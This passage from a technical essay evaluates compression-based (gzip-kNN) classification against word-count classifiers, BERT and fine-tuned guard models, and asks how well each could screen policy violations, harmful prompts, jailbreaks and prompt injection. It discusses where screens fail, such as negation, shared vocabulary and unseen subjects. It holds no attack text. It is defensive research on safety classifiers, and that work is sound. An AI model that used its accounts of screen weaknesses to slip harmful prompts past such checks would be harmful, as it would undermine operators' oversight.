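One paper kept the nearest-neighbour rule and changed only the distance. Its method puts each text in lower case, removes common punctuation and drops words of three letters or fewer. The distance is then one minus the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. The sentences about the flying robots in Japan share one of 14 words, "flying", so their distance is 13/14, or 0.93. The first robot sentence shares no words with the one about the swimmer's medal, so their distance is 1. Unlike gzip, this method doesn't count the "robot" inside "microrobot" as a match, but it also doesn't count "has".

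The other method was a trained linear classifier on TF-IDF word counts, similar to the logistic regression in the 2023 paper. Opitz averaged the scores over seven datasets: 20News, Ohsumed, R8, R52 and the three African news collections. Gzip's average fell from 82.0% with optimistic scoring to 73.0% with realistic scoring, or 75.4% with one neighbour. Word overlap with the same nearest-neighbour rule got 74.4% and 76.5% respectively. The trained linear classifier got 87.8% and BERT 88.1%.

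On these datasets, the bag-of-words classifier comes close to BERT but gzip doesn't. This wasn't obvious from the 2023 paper, partly because its logistic regression was weaker than it needed to be, scoring 54.9% on Ohsumed where Opitz got 68.1%, but mostly because Jiang and colleagues left logistic regression out of the comparison on the unfamiliar datasets, where they reported gzip beating every other method they tested.

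The next table fills that gap, with scores again in percent. The bag-of-words scores are from Opitz, who did not test SogouNews, and the one-neighbour scores are from Schutte. The rest are from Jiang and colleagues.

| Dataset | gzip, as published | gzip, one neighbour | Trained bag-of-words | BERT | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 89.1 | 83.5 | 88.9 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| Kirundi | 90.5 | 85.8 | 89.9 | 87.9 | 87.4 |
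| Swahili | 92.7 | 85.0 | 89.9 | 89.7 | 90.6 |
| SogouNews | 97.5 | 95.1 | – | 95.2 | 95.3 |

Pretraining on English seems to help little in Kinyarwanda, where BERT is no better than gzip and worse than a bag-of-words classifier. Pretraining on Kinyarwanda text is an alternative to using a compressor. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a BERT model pretrained this way reached 88.3% on the same collection. That is about level with the bag-of-words classifier, which needs no pretraining.

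### Five examples per topic

For a screen against new forms of abuse, the few-shot results matter most, but optimistic scoring also distorts them most. With five examples for each of AG News's four topics, the reference set has 20 texts. Two texts drawn at random will include at least one with the right label about 45% of the time. The chance baseline for the published 58.7% is therefore 45%, not the 25% that a single guess would get.

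Opitz repeated the five-shot tests and got 37.4% accuracy for gzip on AG News with one neighbour, and 31.3% with two neighbours and a coin toss to break ties. The coin-toss score is the average of how often the first and second neighbours are right, so the second must have been right about 25% of the time, which is no better than chance.

The table shows five-shot accuracy in percent. The published gzip and BERT scores come from Jiang and colleagues, and the other two columns come from Opitz.

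| Dataset | gzip, as published | gzip, one neighbour | Trained bag-of-words | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 58.7 | 37.4 | 41.9 | 80.3 |
| DBpedia | 62.2 | 50.2 | 73.2 | 96.4 |
| Kinyarwanda | 45.8 | 34.0 | 46.1 | 24.0 |
| Kirundi | 54.1 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 38.6 |
| Swahili | 62.7 | 42.6 | 63.9 | 39.6 |

On English, BERT wins easily even with five examples. In the African languages, the bag-of-words classifier beats both BERT and gzip, including gzip's optimistic scores. Gzip beats BERT on Kinyarwanda and slightly on Swahili, where multilingual BERT is well ahead of both at 55.8%.

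On Kirundi, gzip scores below BERT in Opitz's results but above it in Jiang's reply. The two drew different examples, and with only five per class, chance has a large effect, so the 95% interval around BERT's Kirundi score extends almost ten points either way. BERT's score also depends heavily on the training procedure when examples are this few. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which BERT got only 31.2% on DBpedia from 64 labelled examples, whereas they got 96.4% from 70. I would not read much into either method's lead under these conditions.

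More examples don't close the gap between gzip and word counting. With 100 examples per topic on AG News, Opitz measured 59.9% for gzip with one neighbour and 78.7% for the trained bag-of-words classifier. On Yahoo Answers the figures were 22.7% and 53.3%. The bag-of-words classifier also beat gzip on a set of tweets labelled positive or negative.

### How far better design can take a compressor

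Gzip with nearest neighbours is only one way to classify by compression, and apparently not a very good one. In their September 2026 survey, Hurwitz and colleagues tried several compressors, distance formulas and decision rules on AG News. They compared them with logistic regression, a support vector machine and a one-nearest-neighbour rule, all using TF-IDF counts of words and word pairs. These are the best scores on each side:

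| Training texts | Best compression method (%) | Best word-count method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per topic | 34.4 | 31.4 |
| 5 per topic | 42.6 | 43.6 |
| 10 per topic | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| 1,000 in total | 80.0 | 81.6 |
| All 120,000 | 90.6 | 92.7 |

With little data, compressors and fine-tuned transformers are about even. The smaller tests used 300 test items each, with standard errors of up to 2.4 points, so most of these differences could be noise. The gap on the full set is more reliable because it comes from all 7,600 test items and amounts to a difference of about 160 mistakes. Picking the best of many configurations inflates the scores in both columns, probably more for the compressors, since there were more of them to pick from.

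At the same training budget, the best configuration beat plain gzip with one neighbour by 17.0 points. From five examples per topic upwards, a per-class compression model always scored highest on this dataset. Hurwitz and colleagues did not run NCD on more than 1,000 training texts because of the computation it takes, so the 90.6% does not measure gzip-kNN's accuracy. The comparison also did not include a transformer. BERT scored 94.4% in the 2023 paper, so 90.6% means about five mistakes for every three of BERT's.

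Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in *Low-Resource Fast Text Classification Based on Intra-Class and Inter-Class Distance Calculation*. They cut each class's training text into segments and built a zstandard compressor for each. They used the compressed lengths to find the two most likely classes, then ran gzip-kNN on the examples from those two only. They broke ties by the closest neighbour to avoid the "accuracy inflation" of the 2023 paper. On AG News and R8, their method beat every classifier without pretraining that they tested, including logistic regression on word counts. This is better than plain gzip-kNN's result, but the program is more complicated than the 14 lines that made the idea attractive.

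### The claim that survives

After correction for ties, gzip-kNN still beats some neural networks trained from scratch. With Schutte's one-neighbour scores, it beats four of the eight networks in the 2023 paper on R8 and on R52, three on Ohsumed, two each on AG News and 20News, and none on DBpedia or Yahoo Answers. Some of those networks were weak baselines. For example, fastText scored 57.1% on R52, but Jiang and colleagues note that an earlier study reached 90.9% with it by using pretrained word vectors. The claim that gzip-kNN is "competitive on six of seven datasets" is therefore too strong. It does respectably on small news collections but poorly on large or varied ones.

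The claim that gzip outperforms BERT on all five unfamiliar datasets does not hold. The Filipino test was invalid, and the Kirundi test nearly so. With full training data, gzip roughly matches BERT on Kinyarwanda and SogouNews but trails it by almost five points on Swahili.

The few-shot claim holds up best, in a narrow form. With about five labelled examples per topic, gzip-kNN can beat a fine-tuned pretrained model in a language or script barely covered in the model's pretraining. The clearest case is SogouNews, where BERT scores 22.1%, close to chance for five topics, and gzip stays ahead with random tie-breaking. But a trained bag-of-words classifier, which also needs no GPU, beat gzip in all of these few-shot conditions where Opitz tested it. That classifier relies on spaces to separate words, so a method that works on raw bytes might have an advantage in languages written without spaces.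 None of these experiments used such text.

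## Is a policy violation like a topic?

In nearly all the tests described so far, a classifier sorted texts by subject. A screen has to detect whether a text breaks a rule, and people can discuss the subject of almost any rule without breaking it. Jiang and colleagues advised using their method only to classify topics, and thought it "very possible" that the method would make unexpected mistakes on other tasks.

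### Topic, tone, intent and breach

A text's topic is what it is about, its tone is the attitude its wording conveys, and its intent is what the writer means to do. A text violates policy when it conflicts with the operator's written rules. One of these properties is often a poor guide to the others. For example, both angry and courteous messages can follow or break the rules.

The table shows four new texts, each with one violating and one acceptable example from an imaginary reference set. "Grobs" is an invented slur, and the operator's rules forbid forged documents.

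| New text | Correct label | Violating example | Acceptable example |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a frozen process? | Acceptable | How do I kill a noisy neighbour? | Which command ends a program that hangs? |
| It is cruel to say that grobs are liars. | Acceptable | Everyone knows that grobs are liars. | Mocking people for their origins hurts them. |
| What passwords are easiest to guess? I want to avoid them. | Acceptable | What passwords are easiest to guess? I want to read her email. | How do I choose a login that nobody can crack? |
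| Would you kindly help me write a reference from a boss I never had? | Violating | Forge me a fake job reference now. | Would you kindly help me write a birthday card for my aunt? |

In every row, the new text has a lower NCD to the example with the wrong label.

The question about the frozen process starts with the same 16 characters as the one about the neighbour, counting spaces. gzip can encode those repeated characters in about 17 bits instead of 128. The acceptable example has the right topic, but it shares only the word "a" and the "pro" of "program" and "process" with the question. A reader can tell from "process" what "kill" means here, but gzip can't use one word to interpret another.

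The sentence condemning the slur shares a run of 22 characters with the insult. Anyone who quotes an insult to object to it has to reproduce it, and the more exact the quotation, the more similar the two texts become. Negation changes even fewer characters. "Grobs should not be banned from this town" differs from the hostile version only by the word "not".

The password question shares 47 of its 58 characters with the misuse request, and they differ only in their stated purpose. Many people would send just the first sentence, in which case the careful user and the snoop would send identical texts. No classifier given only the text could tell them apart, whether it used gzip or a large language model. An operator who wants to act on intent needs other evidence, such as the rest of the conversation or the account's history.

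The request for a made-up reference opens with the same polite 33 characters as the request for a birthday card, but shares little more than the word "reference" with the demand for a forgery. Missing this request is the only one of the four errors that lets a violating text through. In a cascade, a better classifier could clear the other three texts after the screen flagged them, but it would never receive this one.

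Whether a text violates policy also depends on who runs the site. A site for theatre companies might allow the same request for an invented reference if it were for a stage prop. gzip-kNN has an advantage here because an operator whose rules change can relabel the affected examples without retraining anything.

I chose these examples to make gzip fail, and a real reference set would hold many more examples. If it included "How do I kill a hung process?" as an acceptable text, that text would be the nearest neighbour of the first question. An operator can fix such errors by adding acceptable texts that resemble the violating examples, but it is hard to know in advance how many a rule needs.

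Researchers check distinctions like these with functional tests, which can consist of pairs of short texts that differ in one respect, such as a negation, and need different labels. gzip-kNN would probably do badly on these pairs, because two texts that differ by one word are almost the same distance from every reference example. Both texts will usually get the same label, which is wrong for one of them, so the classifier could score close to 50% on the pairs even if it did well on ordinary traffic.

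### Why topic results might not carry over

Sports reports share team names and words for scoring that rarely occur in business news, so matching strings are a good guide to the topic. But a policy often permits some texts on a subject and prohibits others, and both kinds use the same vocabulary. They may differ only in a few small words, the word order or who is speaking. NCD is therefore affected much more by the shared vocabulary than by the difference that determines whether a text breaks the rule.

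The acceptable class causes a second problem. Each of the four topics in AG News has its own vocabulary, but the acceptable class in a screen includes everything the rules allow. Suppose someone asks about beekeeping and no reference text mentions bees. The nearest example will be whichever one shares the most stock phrases with the question. If half the reference set is violating, roughly half of such questions might get a violating neighbour. An operator could reduce this risk by flagging a text only when its NCD to a violating example is below some cutoff, but that means giving up the plain majority vote.

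### Tests on tone

Opitz ran the simplest relevant test, on tweets with positive or negative sentiment in equal numbers, so guessing gives 50%. These are the average accuracies over five runs, in percent:

| Examples per class | gzip, one neighbour | Word overlap, one neighbour | Trained bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 54.2 |
| 100 | 53.3 | 55.8 | 58.1 |
| 250 | 54.7 | 57.6 | 64.5 |
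| 1,000 | 55.9 | 59.7 | 69.2 |

With 100 examples per class, gzip scores only 7% of the way from chance to perfect on the tweets, compared with about 47% on AG News with the same number per topic. With 1,000 examples per class, it still reaches only 12% on the tweets.

The nearest-neighbour rule seems to account for more of this failure than gzip does. With 1,000 examples per class, replacing gzip with word overlap gains 3.8 points, and replacing the neighbours with a trained classifier gains another 9.5. The trained classifier can learn to give weight to "love" and "sad" but not to "football", whereas a nearest-neighbour rule learns no weights, so the closest match to a cheerful tweet about football may well be a gloomy tweet about football. Tweets are also short, which makes NCD coarse, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

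NCD can also be combined with learned weights. Meyers and colleagues converted the distances into inputs for trained classifiers, including logistic regression and a support vector machine, and found these often more accurate than plain kNN. Their data included tweets from the Truthseeker dataset, some from suspected bots. They suggest that a better way of encoding the data might help on this dataset.

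The closest thing to a hate-speech test of gzip-kNN comes from a 2024 shared task, a competition in which teams work on the same data. The task was to find "hope speech" in Spanish tweets, and Ibrahim's *Parameter-Free Spanish Hope Speech Detection* describes an entry that used gzip. Hope speech here means tweets that support LGBT people or promote tolerance. Tweets in the other class are hostile to the same community, call for violence or use gender-based insults. Both classes are about the same subject, so a classifier can't separate them by topic alone. That makes the task much closer to screening for harmful text than sorting news is.

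The training set had 700 tweets of each class and the test set had 200 of each. Ibrahim used 11 neighbours, a number chosen by cross-validation, which tests each setting on parts of the training data held out in turn. The competition measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of texts put in a class that belong there. Random guessing would score about 0.50. The gzip system scored 0.660 on tweets about LGBT topics and 0.644 on tweets from unknown domains, an average of 0.652.

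A score of 0.66 was enough for third place, so the task was probably hard for the other teams too. If the error rate were the same for both classes, a screen with that score would miss about a third of the hostile tweets and flag about a third of the supportive ones.

The way Ibrahim prepared the text may have lowered the score. The program removes Spanish stop words (very common words that many systems discard), and stop-word lists usually include "no". The published code also replaces accented letters with spaces, so "corazón" (heart) becomes "coraz n". Keeping negations and accents might help, though two tweets that differ only in "no" would still be close together.

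A different kind of compressor has produced better results. Al-Mahdawi's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Automatic Emotion Recognition in English and Arabic text*, used a separate model for each class, built with PPM, a compressor that predicts each character from the few before it. The models distinguished happiness from sadness with 79.1% accuracy in one collection of blogs and 76.9% in a collection of fairy tales. On LiveJournal blogs, they identified six emotions, including anger and disgust, with 87.4% accuracy. In most cases they outperformed two standard trained classifiers, naive Bayes and a support vector machine.

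So compression can detect some differences in tone. A per-class model may be better suited to this than gzip-kNN because it pools all the examples of a class. A word such as "wonderful" can then make a happy text compress better under the happy model, even if no single stored text resembles it. With kNN, the word helps only if it occurs in a stored text that is already similar in other ways. Per-class models also did better than kNN on the varied questions from Yahoo Answers, which fits this explanation. But nobody seems to have compared the two designs on the same emotional or abusive texts, and Al-Mahdawi's accuracies can't be compared directly with the 0.652 for hope speech, which is a different metric on different data.

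### Violations with a vocabulary of their own

A screen may be able to detect violations from their wording alone if the texts that break a rule look alike. Spam repeats its sales phrases, and people who want to get round a chatbot's rules often copy a prompt that worked for someone else. Some rules concern particular words, such as the names of banned products. Slurs and profanity are common in hate speech and bullying, although people also swear among friends. For violations like these, the wording helps predict the label, so the results on topic classification might be a fair guide to how well a screen would work.

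Berchtold, Mitrović and colleagues, in *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Text with GZIP-KNN*, tested a category that has nothing to do with topic. They used an existing collection of answers that people and ChatGPT had given to the same set of questions, so the two classes covered the same subjects, and the answers were of similar length. The training data and the 10,000 test answers were evenly split between people and ChatGPT. The team compared gzip-kNN with logistic regression, XGBoost (a method that combines many small decision trees) and a GRU, a small neural network. These are the accuracies in percent:

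| Training answers | gzip-kNN | Logistic regression | XGBoost | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 65 | 75 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 88 | 86 | 87 | 81 |
| 5,000 | 89 | 91 | 94 | 90 |

With 100 labelled answers, gzip-kNN is well ahead of the other three methods. An operator who has just discovered a new form of abuse would have similarly few examples. gzip-kNN probably leads because this version of ChatGPT, built on GPT-3.5, used many of the same phrases and sentence patterns whatever the question. gzip can match those phrases directly, while the other methods need more examples to learn which words matter. By 5,000 answers, gzip-kNN has levelled off at 89% and the other three have passed it. The team left out pretrained models such as BERT because they wanted to test only methods that need few resources.

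gzip-kNN did less well on unfamiliar subjects. In a second experiment, the team drew 1,000 training answers from three fields and tested the classifiers on another. gzip-kNN scored 75.3% on general questions, the best of the four methods, and about 74% on finance, where XGBoost reached 80.7%. On medicine, logistic regression reached 95% and XGBoost 94.4%, both ahead of gzip-kNN. With the same number of examples but familiar subjects, gzip-kNN had scored 88%.

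The researchers then limited gzip-kNN to 600 reference texts to keep it reasonably fast, while the other methods trained on all the data. It scored 82.6% on medicine but only 58.7% on questions about computing concepts. XGBoost scored 98.1% on both medicine and finance. When the reference set lacks the subject of a new text, incidental phrases have more influence on which example is closest. A screen's examples of a violation in one subject may therefore be a poor guide to the same violation in another.

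Fake news is an even clearer case of a label that isn't a topic, and compressors classified it very well. In *Efficient Compression-Based Low-resource Text Classification*, de Souza and Freitas used 3,206 news items, mostly in Filipino, half of them fake. They used 80% of the items as the reference set and classified the rest by a vote among the five nearest neighbours. The F1 score was 0.94 with zlib, which uses the same compression method as gzip, and 0.95 with Zstandard.

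A compressor can't check facts, so it must have detected something else that correlates with falsehood in this collection, perhaps the house style of particular websites or a few stories that recur in the fake items. The split ignored where the articles came from, so texts with the same style or story could be in both the training and test sets. The 0.94 is therefore good evidence that a compressor recognises more of the same material, but it doesn't show that it would recognise a false story from a new source. An operator testing a screen could have the same problem if all the violating examples came from one forum and the acceptable ones from another.

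Compression also works well on malware, even though a program is malicious because of its behaviour rather than its subject or spelling. Hurwitz and colleagues compared compressors with conventional classifiers on malware and found that the compressors did better by as much as 27 percentage points when there were only a few examples. Programs in the same malware family often reuse code, so they share long runs of bytes. When people copy prompts or abusive messages, the copies share similar runs of text, at least until people start to rewrite them.

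Nobody appears to have published a test of gzip-kNN on unsafe chatbot prompts, so its performance has to be estimated from these neighbouring tasks. It would probably catch copies of a known attack prompt, because they reuse the same material, as the ChatGPT answers and the malware do. Enforcing a rule that allows chemistry homework but forbids certain syntheses is more like the hope-speech task, because texts on both sides share a subject and many of their words. A useful test would take all its texts from one subject, label them by an actual written rule, and avoid splitting messages from the same author or template between the training and test sets.

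## Fine-tuned and other cheap classifiers on harmful text

Classifiers tested on harmful prompts range from language models with 27 billion parameters to simple lists of word weights. gzip-kNN doesn't have to match the best of them, but an operator has little reason to choose it if another classifier costs about as little to run and catches more violations.

### Guard models, large and small

Most guard models are language models fine-tuned to generate a short label for a prompt, such as "unsafe", often with the category of harm. The larger ones normally need a GPU.

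*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard with versions of 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. Its developers wrote a set of rules with 2,940 subcategories and used language models to generate about 1.26 million prompts from it. Nearly half of these are harmless prompts that resemble a specific kind of harmful request. For arson, they listed words such as "accelerant" and "ignition point" and generated questions that a fire investigator might ask using those words. A network has to learn more than the shared words to classify both kinds of prompt correctly, whereas NCD is low because of those shared words.

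Encoders are a smaller type of guard that processes the whole text at once and outputs scores instead of writing a verdict word by word. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents one with 0.3 billion parameters. It takes the names of the possible labels as input along with the text, and a small network scores each label. On an A100 data-centre GPU, it took 26 milliseconds for a short text, while a guard with 8 billion parameters took 426. It could probably also run on an ordinary processor, since Datta and Rajasekar's classifiers of similar size do.

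Encoders can be smaller still. The developer DeshwalX describes a fine-tuned ELECTRA-small with 14 million parameters in a forum post, *I trained a Prompt Injection Classifier Using a 14M Parameter Discriminator*.

The table shows F1 scores in percent for recognising harmful prompts. Aegis 2.0 is a collection from NVIDIA that covers hate speech, violence, self-harm and similar harms. WildGuardTest, from the Allen Institute for AI, mixes synthetic and human-written prompts.

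| Model | Parameters | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 80.5 | 71.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 73.5 | 70.6 | 51.3 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 68.8 | 86.1 | 68.9 | 88.9 |
| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 81.0 | 86.8 | 75.6 | 81.6 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 74.1 | 86.3 | 71.5 | 88.1 |
| HaloGuard | 4 billion | 87.4 | 89.2 | 84.5 | 96.2 |
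| HaloGuard | 0.8 billion | 83.7 | 87.9 | 83.5 | 95.9 |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 69.0 | 85.2 | – | 87.5 |
| ELECTRA-small | 14 million | – | – | – | 88 |

Model size does not predict accuracy well here. The largest model has the lowest score on WildGuardTest, and the smallest scores about the same as guards 500 times its size. I would treat the ELECTRA figure with some caution, because it covers a single benchmark and comes from the developer's own post. The same post reports a perfect F1 for detecting jailbreaks, which may mean that the jailbreaks in that test share an easily recognised style.

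Small encoders have weaknesses too. Zaratiana and colleagues list sensitivity to harmless "trigger words" as one of the problems they still want to fix. On model responses from XSTest, a benchmark with many harmless prompts that contain alarming words, GLiGuard scored 74.3, while the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard scored 94.7.

### Embeddings with a light classifier

A design that takes less compute leaves the pretrained network unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its output. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) used a network with 33 million parameters to turn each prompt into an embedding of 384 numbers. They then trained seven light classifiers on the embeddings of 26,000 prompts, half of them harmful. One was kNN with five neighbours, so the experiment shows how the nearest-neighbour rule compares with six other classifiers that have the same information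 about each text.

At the same threshold, kNN had a recall of 86.0%, compared with 94.7% for logistic regression and 95.9% for the best classifier, a gradient-boosting method similar to XGBoost. kNN was the most precise of the seven classifiers, so a lower threshold might have closed part of the gap in recall. But the threshold was already lenient at 0.25. If the five neighbours counted equally, two harmful ones were enough to flag a prompt.

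AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen violating text scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. kNN reached 0.969, logistic regression 0.984 and gradient boosting 0.990. The nearest-neighbour rule therefore performs worse even with good embeddings, though the gap is smaller than in Opitz's tests on the tone of tweets, where a trained classifier beat word overlap by almost ten points.

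These scores probably overstate how well the classifiers would work on real traffic. The harmless prompts in both training and testing came from one collection, AlpacaEval, and the harmful ones came from others, so the classifiers could raise their scores by recognising a source's style. The false alarm figures also conflict. The best classifier's precision implies about 120 false alarms among the 2,000 harmless test prompts, but Ahmed and colleagues report that none of those prompts scored above 0.027, far below the threshold.

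On a T4, a modest GPU, the system took 35 milliseconds to compute the embedding and usually much less to run the classifier.

### Word weights and a linear support vector machine

The lightest serious rival is a linear support vector machine that uses TF-IDF word counts and no neural network. Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025) used one in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*. To classify a prompt, the program multiplies each count by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff, which takes very little computation on an ordinary processor.

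The paper's dataset has 30,937 prompts, about two-thirds of them attacks, with more than 2,000 held back for testing. The classifier blocked 96.5% of the attacks but also 13% of the harmless prompts. The text describes the 96.5% as the share of harmless prompts let through, but the results table counts harmless prompts as the positive class, so "specificity" there means the share of attacks blocked. An operator relying on the text would expect false alarms on 3.5% of harmless prompts, rather than the 13% shown in the table.

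The same system included a store of known attacks. It compared the embedding of each new prompt with the stored ones and blocked the prompt if the nearest was close enough, much as gzip-kNN might do with NCD. The store seems to have added nothing. In Rao and colleagues' tests, a pair of pretrained classifiers blocked 50.6% of the attacks with or without the store. The support vector machine blocked 96.5%, both alone and combined with the classifiers and the store. The store's distance cutoff may have been too strict, but the result is still a reason not to assume that new attacks will closely resemble old ones.

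gzip-kNN would have to compete with this kind of classifier most directly, because both depend on the wording of a text and neither needs a GPU.

### kNNGuard keeps the rule and changes the distance

Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, kept the nearest-neighbour rule and replaced the distance. Their guard compares prompts by a language model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes a text. The language model needs no fine-tuning. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, sets out the procedure:

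1. The operator collects a reference set of 50 acceptable and 50 violating prompts.
2. The program puts an instruction in front of each prompt, telling the language model what to classify. It runs the model once and stores the activations at the last token (a word or word fragment) from nine evenly spaced layers.
3. A new prompt goes through the same steps. In each layer, the program finds the 13 reference prompts with the smallest cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers.
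4. Each neighbour votes with a weight of 1/d, where d is its distance. With y = 1 for a violating neighbour and y = 0 for an acceptable one, the layer's score is Σ(y/d) / Σ(1/d), summed over the 13 neighbours.
5. The program averages the nine scores, giving more weight to layers where the two classes in the reference set are further apart.

kNNGuard also computes a nearest-neighbour score from ordinary sentence embeddings. If one of the two scores is clearly further from 0.5, the program uses that one, and otherwise it blends them.

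Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026), a summary from the security company that developed the method with Lancaster University, reports an average F1 of 87.4% across six areas. In the three that mostly test whether a prompt is on topic, kNNGuard scored 99.1%, 99.3% and 95.3%. If 87.4% is a plain average, the other three (general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection) average about 77%. So kNNGuard is still much better at judging topics than at detecting violations, even though its distance measure is much richer than gzip's. Mindgard reports 79.2% for Nemotron Safety Guard V2, a fine-tuned guard, on the safety areas that guard covers. kNNGuard therefore seems to lead the overall ranking mainly because of its topic scores.

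Ronchetti's tests come closer to isolating the effect of the distance, because they score activations and sentence embeddings separately with the same reference prompts and voting rule. The table gives AUROC for prompts longer than 256 tokens, averaged over two language models with about 4 billion parameters each. "False answers" tests whether an answer agrees with a passage supplied with it.

| Task and length of text | Reference prompts | Activations | Sentence embeddings |
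|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, 257–1,000 tokens | Short | 0.682 | 0.809 |
| Harmful content, 257–1,000 tokens | Long | 0.782 | 0.874 |
| Harmful content, over 1,000 tokens | Short | 0.554 | 0.785 |
| Harmful content, over 1,000 tokens | Long | 0.722 | 0.894 |
| False answers, 257–1,000 tokens | Mixed | 0.853 | 0.499 |

A small sentence encoder did better than the activations of a much larger language model at detecting harmful content in long prompts, although Mindgard describes sentence embeddings as relying on surface-level similarity. This is probably because the harmful subject was present throughout the prompts. Ronchetti embedded pieces from the beginning, middle and end, and each piece alone was enough for an AUROC above 0.8.

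The result reverses on false answers, where embeddings do no better than guessing. A false answer may have the same subject and nearly the same words as a true one, so the classifier has to compare the answer with the passage. The activations help because the language model has processed the instruction, passage and answer together.

gzip resembles the sentence encoder in that both compare texts without any instruction about the rule. It would probably be just as helpless with false answers. Its chances look better for violations with a recognisable subject, although a sentence encoder can match synonyms there and gzip can't.

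The length of the reference texts also matters, whichever distance measure is used. For prompts above 1,000 tokens, replacing short reference prompts with long ones raised the AUROC of activations from 0.554 to 0.722. NCD is itself sensitive to text length, so an operator using gzip might also want separate reference sets for short and long texts.

kNNGuard needs a language model whose activations the operator can read, so a business that rents its chatbot would have to run a separate open model. The method avoids training but still has to run the model on each prompt, which Mindgard reports takes about 47 milliseconds.

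### Why the scores can't be lined up

The 96.5% for word weights can't be compared directly with the 87.9% for HaloGuard, because the first is recall on attacks and the second is F1 on harmful content. Most other pairs of scores here have similar problems.

Safety policies differ widely. *GuardSet-X* (2025) built a benchmark from more than 1,000 safety rules, extracted from over 150 policy documents in fields such as finance, law and education. A guard built for one set of rules can fail badly on another. In Rao and colleagues' tests, ShieldGemma blocked only 4.6% of the attacks. They used a small version, but it probably failed mainly because ShieldGemma checks for a few kinds of harmful content, and a prompt that tries to override an application's instructions may contain none of them.

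A benchmark's labels can reflect a policy that an operator wouldn't choose. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases where their model disagreed with the benchmark labels and judged the label wrong in 51.5% of them. For example, the benchmarks label "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. The developers applied their own rules, so the 51.5% partly reflects a disagreement about policy, and the operator of a children's site might prefer the benchmark's label.

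Class balance changes F1 even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose a screen has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Its F1 would be 0.92 if half the test prompts were harmful, but 0.70 on ToxicChat's test set, where about 7% are toxic. Some benchmarks, such as SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench's set of harmful requests, contain no harmless prompts, so a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

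Averages over several benchmarks have the same problem. Zaratiana and colleagues averaged five benchmarks, including those two, and PolyGuard-Qwen scored highest among the guards they compared. Without SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, NemoGuard averages slightly higher, at 83.1 against 82.8 for PolyGuard-Qwen. The scores for these rival guards match those in *HaloGuard 1.0* to the last decimal, so both teams probably took them from earlier publications and ran only their own models.

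*GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) criticises published evaluations of attack detectors for tuning the threshold separately on each dataset and not disclosing which threshold they used. An operator has to choose one threshold before the traffic arrives. The criticism is sound, although Goehausen and Sousa work for a company that sells a detector. GLiGuard has a milder form of the same problem. Its developers used the test benchmarks to compare four rules for combining its outputs and reported the rule with the best average F1, which raised that average from 87.0 to 87.7.

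Finally, some test sets resemble the training data more than others do. Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on WildGuardTrain, the companion of WildGuardTest. HaloGuard's developers modelled the style of their generated prompts on the training portions of public benchmarks. This is legitimate, but both guards may score higher on those benchmarks than on an operator's own traffic. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that one small guard's macro F1 was 0.937 on a Russian test set and 0.813 on Aegis 2.0.

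Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is the closest thing to a common test. It compares current guards on the same 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest, and notes that no common standard exists for evaluating guards. NVIDIA was a partner in the project, and its own guards were among those tested. The comparison did not include any classifier based on embeddings, word weights or compression.

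### Changing the policy

When a forum bans a new product, its operator wants the screen to cover it by the next day. With gzip-kNN, the operator only has to edit the reference set, and the change takes effect immediately.

kNNGuard is nearly as quick to change. Mindgard reports that computing the activations for a reference set of 100 prompts took 7.95 seconds. With 13,854 prompts it took 6.89 minutes, while fine-tuning the same language model took 6.97 hours, even with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights. HaloGuard's full training runs took 8 hours for the small version and 31 hours for the large one, on two H100 GPUs, after its developers had generated the data.

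Light classifiers don't have this problem, because refitting a linear support vector machine on 28,000 word-count vectors normally takes seconds or minutes on a laptop. Needing no training is therefore a real advantage over fine-tuned guards, but it hardly matters when the alternative is a linear word-count classifier. With any of these methods, most of the work is likely to be finding and labelling the examples.

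Guards that read a written policy need no new examples. Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma with written policies. GLiGuard also takes its labels as part of the input, but its developers describe choosing among the tasks and labels it supports, so it would probably still need training to apply an entirely new rule.

Adding one example may also be too little to change a nearest-neighbour classifier's verdict. If 11 neighbours vote equally, as in Ibrahim's hope-speech system, a single new violating example can't change the verdict on a prompt whose other ten neighbours are acceptable. kNNGuard weights each neighbour by its inverse distance, so one very close example can outweigh the rest. Suppose the new example is at a distance of 0.02 and the other 12 neighbours are acceptable examples at 0.5. The new example has a weight of 50 and the others total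 24, so the layer's score is 50/74, or 0.68, and the violating side wins. At a distance of 0.05, the score would be 0.45 and the violating side would lose. gzip-kNN could use the same weights, with a small minimum distance to avoid dividing by zero.

### Languages with little training data

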